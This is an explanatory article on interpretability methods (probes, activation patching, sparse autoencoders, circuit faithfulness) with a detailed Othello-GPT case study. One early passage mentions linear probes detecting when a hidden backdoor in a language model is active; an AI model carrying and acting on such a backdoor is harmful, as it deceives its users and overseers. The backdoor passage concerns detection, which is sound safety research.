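# When probes, patching and dictionary features give conflicting answers about a neural network

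## Probes, patching and dictionary features: what each one measures

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, with the aim of describing them as algorithms people can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network without changing it and those that alter something inside it and measure the effect. Probes and dictionary features start from observation, while activation patching intervenes. Researchers often apply several of these tools to one model and sometimes get conflicting results. A probe may predict a property almost perfectly from a layer where patching has no effect, or a dictionary may lack an entry for a property that a probe detects easily. Interpreting such a conflict requires knowing what each tool computes and what its users assume.

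### Layers, activations and directions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, made of several heads that move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector x. Each adds its output to it:

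x′ = x + Attn(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls these equations to show that the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything earlier components have added. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts it into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

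An activation x is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position for a given input. A direction is a unit vector d in the same space, and the dot product d·x measures how far the activation extends along it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to one direction, so researchers can measure the concept with a dot product and strengthen it by adding more of d to x. Barez and colleagues treat this as an approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but nobody has established that it occurs in large language models.

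### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations, while the network itself stays fixed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, provide a compact example. They trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then tried to predict from its 512-number activations whether a given square was empty, black or white. Their linear probe is

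p = softmax(Wx)

Here W is a table of weights with one row per answer. Wx therefore gives three scores, each a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. Their nonlinear probe inserts a hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This lets the probe detect, for instance, that exactly one of two entries is large, which no single weighted sum can do.

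High accuracy on new inputs shows that the property is decodable, meaning that the activation contains enough information to predict it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that the network may not use this information, because later layers may ignore it. Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, where a probe has to raise an alarm but not explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected when a hidden backdoor in a language model was active, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 50% is guessing.)

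Probe accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. Always guessing "empty" gets 47% of Othello squares wrong, but Li and colleagues found that linear probes trained on a network with random weights got only 27 to 29% wrong. An untrained network preserves some information about its input, so only the improvement over that error rate can reflect anything training produced. Hewitt and Liang introduced another safeguard in 2019. They trained the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracted its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. A probe flexible enough to fit random labels well therefore gets a low score even if it also fits the real ones.

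Anyone who uses a probe also assumes that the labelled property is the right one to look for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds because the activations identify the word. Most words belong mainly to one category, so the probe can score well even if the network has no separate representation of nouns and verbs.

The other assumption concerns the probe's functional form. If a linear probe fails, the property may be absent, or present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. A nonlinear probe may be able to extract it, but a powerful one may also compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), quotes an older view that linear probes reveal features the network uses, while complex probes risk inferring features it does not. The warning about complex probes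 is sound, but linear probes can also find features the network doesn't use, because unused information can be encoded linearly. A failed probe rules out only what that kind of probe, with that much training data, could have found.

### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with its value on another and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, say, the output of one MLP layer. Next comes a run on the Colosseum prompt in which the saved output overwrites the model's own. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer's output carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. In general terms:

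effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the patch)

M is a measure of the output. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Probabilities are harder to compare because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also mislead, because in a run that favours the wrong answer, a patch that breaks the model will lower that answer's logit and look like a partial repair.

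The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the experiment does not detect components that process English or represent that a place name should come next. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate components that deal with language.

Researchers can patch in either direction. In denoising, they restore a correct activation in a corrupted run and check whether the right answer comes back, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, they put a corrupted activation into a correct run and check whether the right answer disappears, which tests whether the correct activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

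Noising and denoising can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron, which fires when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Damaging either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, but restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, so denoising finds only the neuron. The head and the word "Peace" form an AND gate. With an OR gate, where either of two components is enough, restoring one repairs the behaviour, but damaging one has no effect because the other still works.

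A positive result thus supports only the narrow causal claim that this activation was sufficient (or necessary) for this difference between these prompts, with the rest of the model in the state the experiment put it in. A null result is weaker evidence. After denoising, it may mean that the component only has an effect in combination with another; after noising, it may mean that another component compensated. It is reasonable to conclude that the component is irrelevant only if both directions show no effect, and even then it could matter on other prompts.

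Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with its value on another input, which is the same operation as noising. The three can give different results because they remove different information. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the dataset, and resampling from a well-chosen input preserves everything the two inputs share. Zero has no special meaning in the network, and *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on an interpretability library for reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction.

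The main assumption behind both patching and ablation is that the model can process the edited state normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two coordinates to show how easily this fails. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r, and two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to its centre. Taking the first coordinate from the first activation and the second from the other gives a patched activation at (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also found that several common intervention methods produce activations outside the natural range in real models.

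Divergence is often harmless, because the change may lie in directions that later layers ignore. It is harmful when it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use, especially if that pathway happens to produce the expected answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to test how easily this could be detected. The added units were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them. Measuring how far the patched activation lay from natural ones, the obvious check, did not work. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

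It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units operating outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training it on the results of interventions. They barred DAS from the part of the activation most likely to carry the real signal, and about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on abnormal activity. Their check mostly misses pathways in which every unit stays in range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures don't show that the other interventions were sound. Still, the results suggest that interventions found by an optimiser deserve more suspicion than plain swaps between two similar prompts.

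### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary features

Probes and patching experiments need a researcher to name a property or choose a pair of prompts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active items of a large dictionary. In the standard version that Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, use as a baseline, an encoder E computes how strongly each item is active, and a decoder D adds up the items' directions:

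f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is a direction of length one, and the matching entry of f is its activation strength; together they make up one dictionary feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation strength, and λ sets the balance between the two. Fixing the directions at length one prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty without becoming sparser, which it could otherwise do by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

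Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves. One feature was active when the player to move had a knight on f3. They looked for features with a precision of at least 95%, meaning that the board has the stated property at least 95% of the time when the feature is active. Even with high precision, the knight feature may be inactive on many boards that have a knight on f3.

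Finding such a feature supports the claim that a direction learned without labels tracks the concept on the inputs examined. This is only a correlation, much like the one a probe finds. To show more than a correlation, Barez and colleagues recommend intervening on the feature. Removing it should remove the concept from the output, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither intervention should change much else.

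The absence of a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent that concept. In feature absorption, a feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The information is still there, but in the more specific feature. A missing concept may also appear if the SAE is trained again. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half the features reappear when the same SAE is trained from a different random start.

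SAEs are based on sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s to model how the brain represents images. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) explains that SAEs inherit the assumption that data are linear combinations of underlying concepts, with only a few present at a time. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) traces the design to the linear representation and superposition hypotheses. A concept that lies along a curved surface in activation space does not fit these assumptions, because no single direction corresponds to it. An SAE can also miss a concept that is rare, or that changes the activation only slightly, even if the model's behaviour depends on it. This is because a feature improves the training objective only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the sparsity penalty. Transcoders, which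 learn to reproduce what a layer computes, and the attribution graphs that researchers build from them, have versions of the same problem.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. A well-known example, from work by Elhage and colleagues in 2021, handles repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. A later head, at the second B, uses that information to attend to the position of C and raises the score of C. The circuit consists of both heads and the connection between them.

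Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. A common way to put it on a scale is

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(ablated)) / (M(full model) − M(ablated))

where M(ablated) is the score with the circuit ablated as well. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone recovers the full model's score, and 0 that it does no better than the ablated model. Nothing keeps the result between those limits. Some attention heads consistently lower the score for the right answer, and a circuit that omits them can exceed 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that half of the helpful components, with all the harmful ones left out, may look like a complete explanation.

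Some authors call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary, meaning that removing it destroys the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

High faithfulness supports the claim that the circuit is sufficient on the tested prompts, under the chosen ablation. It does not show that the circuit is the smallest or only one that would pass. Low faithfulness may mean that the circuit is missing an important component, but the ablation itself may also be the cause. Testing a circuit usually means overwriting most of the model's activations at once, which is much less likely than a single-layer patch to leave the model in a state it can process normally.

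## When two results about a model really contradict each other

Two results about a neural network contradict each other only if they cannot both be true, which requires that they answer the same question about the same model, layer, inputs and variable. Suppose one researcher finds that a probe predicts a review's sentiment from layer 10, and another finds that patching layer 20 does not change how the model classifies the review. Both results can be true because they answer different questions about different layers. But if two researchers patch the same attention head on the same prompts, measure the same logit difference, and report effects of +2 and −2, at least one of them is wrong, unless the margins of error are very wide.

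Two methods can share a label but measure different variables, and the difference is easy to overlook. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared several ways of editing activations to make language models mention a topic such as coffee or yoga. One was the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into next-token scores as if it came from the last layer. Its edits were nearly perpendicular to those based on SAEs, even where both succeeded, which would be puzzling if there were a single "coffee direction". Bhalla and colleagues suspect that SAEs mostly capture what the text has already mentioned, while the logit lens captures which token comes next. If this conjecture is right, one method's "coffee" means that coffee has come up, and the other's means that the next word is "coffee".

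### The questions inside "does the model represent X?"

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. Their example is a model that refuses some requests. Even if researchers can decode refusal from one layer, that layer may not compute it, because earlier layers may encode something else that affects both the layer's activations and the decision. If changing those activations makes the model refuse, the layer has a causal effect under the tested conditions, but the model may normally rely on a different mechanism.

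The question "does the model represent X?" can mean any of the following:

- **Is X decodable?** Can a probe predict X from the activation?
- **Is X used?** Does changing the information about X change the output in the way its content predicts?
- **Is it needed?** Does the behaviour fail when researchers remove or corrupt the information?
- **Is it enough?** Does restoring this information alone bring the behaviour back in a corrupted run?
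- **Is X a separate unit in the model's own coding?** Or is it part of something broader, or a combination of narrower items?

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They ask whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder can't extract that information until the brain has processed the signals further. Conversely, a rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a form that is easy to decode, even if knowing the texture doesn't help the rat find food.

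Some disputes are about the word "represent". Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the activations carry information about X, the system uses this information for its task, and an activation can misrepresent X. An activation misrepresents X when it leads later layers to treat an input as having a property it lacks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion and objects to tying representation to a particular task. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model represents X.

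The question about separate units is the hardest to test. According to Joshi and colleagues, a dictionary feature for X shows only that X appears in one sparse description that reconstructs the activations well. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite experiments by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Whether X has its own feature therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

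### Which answers can be true together

A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use. For example, a translation model's activations might show that the source text was in capital letters even if this has no effect on the translation. A model can also use a property that a linear probe misses, because the probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, and a later MLP may be able to extract more than that.

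A model can use information without needing it. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Certain heads copy the name to the output, but if researchers ablate one of them, a backup head that is normally inactive partly replaces it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 1 to the right answer's logit would lower that logit by only 0.3. Both numbers are correct, because the first measures what the head contributes in a normal run and the second measures what the model loses without it.

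Claims about circuits are often compatible for a similar reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that if two parallel pathways can each produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them will pass a faithfulness test, whichever one it is. Two groups of researchers can therefore report different sufficient circuits and both be right, but their results contradict each other if either group claims that its circuit is the only sufficient one.

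Some pairs of results cannot both be true. "A linear probe predicts X with 95% accuracy" contradicts "no linear probe can predict X better than chance" if both refer to the same activations and inputs. Restoring a given activation in the same corrupted run also cannot both repair the behaviour and have no effect on it.

Attribution patching and activation patching can really contradict each other because they target the same quantity. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect that activation patching measures. If the estimate is +1 and the actual patch gives −1, the estimate is wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, which a simple gradient estimate does not fully capture.

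### A toy model in which three tools give three answers

A model with only two coordinates is enough to make a probe, a patching experiment and an SAE appear to disagree. Suppose a property c is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. The activation consists of

u = c + n

v = 0.1c

where n is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's output is simply u, so v has no effect on it.

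A linear probe predicts c as au + bv. Its mean squared error is

(1 − a − 0.1b)² + a²

The last term is the noise that enters the prediction through u. The error is zero only if a = 0 and b = 10, so least squares gives u zero weight and multiplies v by ten. This probe decodes c perfectly. If it had access only to u and predicted c from the sign of u, it would be right about 84% of the time.

The patching experiment uses two inputs, one with c = +1 and activation (1.3, 0.1), and the other with c = −1 and activation (−0.7, −0.1). Copying v from the second input into the first gives (1.3, −0.1), which flips the probe's prediction from +1 to −1 but leaves the output at 1.3. Copying u instead gives (−0.7, 0.1), which changes the output to −0.7 while the probe still predicts +1.

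The SAE needs two dictionary items per coordinate, one for positive and one for negative values, because activation strengths cannot be negative. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the four items point exactly along the axes. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a common form of the training objective with a squared reconstruction error. If the sparsity penalty is the sum of the strengths, representing a coordinate of size s with an item of strength f costs

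(s − f)² + λf

The loss is lowest when f = s − λ/2, or f = 0 if that is negative. The size of v is always 0.1, so with λ = 0.2 its items never activate. The items for u activate whenever its size exceeds 0.1, which happens on about 95% of inputs. Leaving out v barely affects the reconstruction, because u has a variance of 2, while v has a variance of 0.01, which is about 0.5% of the total.

When the item for positive u is active, c is +1 only about 86% of the time, which is below the 95% precision threshold that Karvonen and colleagues applied to their chess features. By that standard, the dictionary has no feature for c.

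| Question about c | Answer for u | Answer for v |
|---|---|---|
| Is it decodable? | Yes, with about 84% accuracy | Yes, perfectly |
| Is this copy used? | Yes | No |
| Is this copy needed? | Yes | No |
| Is this copy enough? | Yes | No |
| Does it have a dictionary feature at λ = 0.2? | Items for u exist, but they track c imprecisely | No |

All these results are correct, but the SAE's also depends on how strongly its training penalises an extra feature. With λ = 0.1, the items for v would activate with strength 0.05 and identify c perfectly, even though the model is the same. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) predicts that SAEs will detect factors on low-variance directions better than diagnostics based directly on variance, so a real SAE need not miss something like v.

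The null result for v also does not show that the model makes no use of c, since information about c reaches the output through u. Harding's test for use accounts for this by requiring an intervention that reduces the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way later layers decode X. Erasing v alone would not qualify, because a probe could still predict c from u.

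On about 16% of inputs, the noise gives u the wrong sign, and the output is wrong while the probe on v is right. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a real model. In one task, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong candidate.

The patching result also has real counterparts. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from activations in Llama-2-7B. They swapped the part of the activation along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to the other person's. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1, even though it was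 worse at predicting birth years. Least squares can give large weights to directions with little variance, as it does to v.

The separation is usually less clean than in the toy model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked Gemma-2-9B to judge statements as true or false and decomposed a truth probe into SAE features. Ablating 16 features that mattered to the probe but ranked low in estimated influence on the output flipped 6% of the model's answers, compared with 13% for 16 features that ranked high on both counts and 1% for random features. The features that mattered mainly to the probe still had some effect on behaviour, so it is better here to treat "used" and "unused" as matters of degree.

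### Whether every conflict can be explained away

The risk of separating the questions is that a researcher could respond to any disagreement by saying that the tools measured different things, and then no result would count against a claim.

But such an explanation can be tested. If v is decodable but unused, patching it should change the probe's prediction but not the model's output. If the output had changed, the explanation would have been false.

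An explanation for why two results disagree is only a hypothesis until someone runs the relevant test. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, discuss a disagreement about whether SAE features are good inputs for text classifiers. One study found that classifiers using these features had an advantage over those based on the last token's activation. In another, the advantage shrank when the comparison included classifiers that combined ordinary activations from all tokens. The weaker baseline may not explain the whole disagreement, because both studies examined ways of combining tokens and they also differed in other respects. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that settling the matter would require an experiment with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier.

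Even when two measurements are compatible, a conclusion drawn from one may contradict the other. The null patching result is consistent with the probe's accuracy on v, but it contradicts the claim that the model bases its output on v. Once the questions are separated, much of the remaining conflict comes from claims like this, which go beyond what was measured. The rest comes from incompatible measurements of the same quantity.

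Interventions can also lead researchers to claim too much. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses the term "nuisance alternative" for a process that would produce the same number even if the model didn't use the information as claimed. For example, a few components may account for most of an effect only because the model needs them to produce any fluent text. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare them with other components of similar general importance.

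A conflict is easiest to explain away when the original claim was vague. Almost any result is compatible with "this head matters for grammar", whereas a smaller drop would refute "mean-ablating this head on these prompts lowers the logit difference by at least 1". Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims and, in their judgment, none included a test that could refute them. The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it. A follow-up with 30 papers had similar results, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic metadata, so it is weak evidence about what the full papers contained. Lin and Liu ask authors to test their core assumptions, or at least to state what finding would count against them.

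Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. They also require an explanation to match both the model's outputs and its intermediate activations. Researchers can then choose between two explanations that predict the same outputs if they predict different intermediate activations.

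## Othello-GPT: linear probes, nonlinear probes and dictionaries on one board

Li and colleagues studied a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations with a nonlinear probe but not with a linear one, and concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. A year later, other researchers read the board from the same model with a linear probe. Othello is well suited to comparing probes because a short program can work out the true board from the list of moves, which makes a probe's errors easy to count.

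In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game, but an occupied tile never becomes empty.

Li and colleagues trained their eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of tiles, such as D3 or C5, with no colours and no picture of the board, and its task is to predict the next move. The trained model's top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93% for an untrained one. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any of the games that open with C5 (a quarter of the game tree) still had an error rate of only 0.02%. To predict legal moves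 this well, the model presumably has to represent the state of the board, and the dispute was about the form of that representation.

### Colour probes and turn-relative probes

For each tile, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict "black", "white" or "empty". The linear probes got at least 20.4% of tiles wrong, only modestly better than the 26.7% they got wrong at best on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer cut the error rate to 1.7%. Since a powerful probe may compute a property itself, Li and colleagues also tried the nonlinear probe on the random network. It got at least 25.4% of tiles wrong there, so it could not work out the board from the moves alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model represents the board, in a form that appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

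Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but changed the labels. Their linear probe predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). They also report results for the older colour probes:

| Type of probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
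|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

These numbers should not be combined with those of Li and colleagues, whose best linear colour probe was about 80% accurate. The baselines differ even more. Linear probes on a random network were 71 to 73% accurate in the earlier paper but only 34 to 37% in the later one, which is worse than always guessing "empty". Probes are better compared within one paper, and in the later paper changing the labels changes accuracy by almost 25 percentage points.

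Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own 8-layer model in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and found nearly the same gap. Their linear probes peaked at 75.8% accuracy for colours and 99.5% for "mine" and "yours".

The model predicts moves for both players in turn. The rule for a legal move is the same for both if it refers to a player's own discs and the opponent's, rather than to black and white, the natural labels for a person watching a game. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves. These heads would help the model compute whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

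### Why a linear probe cannot read the colour

A little algebra explains why changing the labels matters so much. For an occupied tile, let

t = +1 if black is about to move, −1 if white is

m = +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, −1 if it belongs to the opponent

c = +1 if the disc is black, −1 if it is white

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. In both cases t and m have the same sign, so

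c = t·m

Suppose that t and m are balanced, meaning that each is +1 half of the time, and that they are independent. The covariance between c and any linear function at + bm + k is then the average of

tm(at + bm + k) = am + bt + ktm

because t² = m² = 1. All three terms average zero, so colour is uncorrelated with every linear function of turn and ownership. A probe that computes a weighted sum can't do better than guess, even if the activation contains both t and m perfectly.

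The activation has 512 entries and covers 64 tiles, but the argument still applies if turn and ownership lie along separate directions and nothing else in the activation is related to colour. Real positions are also roughly balanced. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sampled 1,000 positions from moves 10 to 34. On average, the player about to move had about 12 discs and the opponent about 13, not counting the two tiles that the next move changed.

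A hidden layer removes the difficulty. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the product exactly:

c = ReLU(t + m) + ReLU(−t − m) − 1

If t and m are equal, one unit outputs 2 and c is +1. If they differ, both units output 0 and c is −1. The nonlinear probe can therefore succeed by reading two linearly encoded variables and multiplying them. The random-network control could not have revealed this, because a random network does not supply m, and without it the probe would have to replay the whole game, which is much harder than one multiplication.

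The algebra also predicts roughly how badly a linear colour probe should do. In the data of Li and colleagues, about 53% of tiles are empty, and a linear probe can identify these because a tile is occupied as soon as its name appears in the move list. If the probe identifies all the empty tiles and guesses the colours of the rest, its accuracy is

0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76

This is close to the 75% and 76% in the two later papers. Li and colleagues measured a somewhat higher 80%, perhaps because a tile's position and the stage of the game make some colours easier to guess.

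The problem disappears if t is fixed, because colour and ownership are then the same variable up to a sign. Karvonen and colleagues used this in their experiments on Othello and chess models, taking activations only from positions where white was about to move. They also cite earlier work on the chess model in which linear probes succeeded for "mine" and "yours" but failed for "white" and "black".

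The measurements of Li and colleagues were sound, and later work reproduced their pattern. Their mistake was to infer from a failed colour probe that the board has no simple linear form. But whether a representation is linear depends on the variable chosen to describe it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that computes gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. A neuron equal to the squared distance represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, and it is partly a matter of taste which description is more natural.

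### Editing the board inside the model

Accurate probes don't show that the model uses the board to choose its moves, so both groups tried to change the board inside the model. Li and colleagues took an activation and adjusted it by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe reported a board with one tile altered. They repeated this at each later layer, because otherwise information about the original board would reach those layers from earlier ones. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of a probe direction to the activation at every layer:

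x′ = x + αd

Here d is, for example, the "mine" direction for tile E6, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Both groups then checked whether the model's predictions fitted the altered board. If N moves are legal on that board, they took the model's top N moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each wrong move therefore counts twice. Over 1,000 test cases, Nanda and colleagues report the following averages:

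| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Emptying a tile | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.10 errors is equivalent to one wrong move in every 20 boards. Li and colleagues' test set also included boards that cannot arise in legal play. Edits reduced the errors on these boards from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model was not just recalling positions from its training.

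The success of edits based on the nonlinear probe is consistent with the model encoding ownership. The move list fixes whose turn it is, so making a black disc white and changing its owner are the same edit. The edits therefore show that the model uses information about who owns each tile, but they don't decide between the two descriptions. The case for the linear description rests on the probe results and on its simplicity, since one vector addition can make the same edit as many steps of gradient descent.

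Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found places where the board was decodable but editing it had no effect. In the last two layers of their 8-layer model, probes were close to their peak accuracy but edits did not influence the next move, probably because the model has finished using the board by then. A one-layer model they trained played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing the board did not change its moves in the expected way. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer did use the board. These results come from only 50 games per condition, and a failed single-layer edit is weaker evidence than a successful one.

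Probes can also find unexpected variables. Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the direction for a flipped disc, the model's predictions shifted towards the board on which that disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit was less precise than edits to the board state, but it suggests that the model encodes more than which tiles are "mine", "yours" and "empty".

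### What dictionaries recover

An SAE trains without labels, so the mistaken assumption about colours behind the first linear probes could not affect it. But in a 2024 experiment that Cao and colleagues cite, an SAE had good features for only 9 of 180 board properties that linear probes could detect. The experiment used a less accurate copy of the model, and later changes to the SAE's design and layer raised the number to only 33 of the 180.

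Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture, and scored them in two ways. Both scores use F1, which combines a feature's precision P with its recall R (how often the feature is active when the property is present):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

**Coverage** measures whether single features correspond to single properties. For each property, such as "E4 is mine", Karvonen and colleagues find the feature that predicts it best. They count a feature as active if it exceeds a fraction of its maximum strength, choosing the fraction that gives the best score. Coverage is the average F1 of these best features over all properties.

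**Board reconstruction** measures whether the features together represent the board. For each property, Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to list the features that predict it with at least 95% precision. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a property is present whenever any feature on its list is active. They compute F1 for each board and average the results.

Their best scores were:

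| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(A separate breakdown in the appendix has lower SAE scores for the chess board, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.)

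The gap between 0.52 and 0.95 arises because many features detect combinations of tiles. Karvonen and colleagues give the chess example of a feature for "white pawn on e4, white knight on f3". There is a white pawn on e4 whenever the feature is active, so its precision for the pawn is perfect, but it misses the boards that have the pawn but not the knight. Suppose four such features each detect the pawn on a different quarter of the boards that have it. Each has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, so the coverage score for the pawn is 0.4. Together the four detect the pawn every time, so reconstruction is perfect.

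The SAE therefore captures most of the information about the board, but spreads it over features that don't match the tiles one by one. Researchers also need labelled games to find out which features to combine when reconstructing the board. A linear probe still does better on both scores, and Karvonen and colleagues take the gap as a sign that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations.

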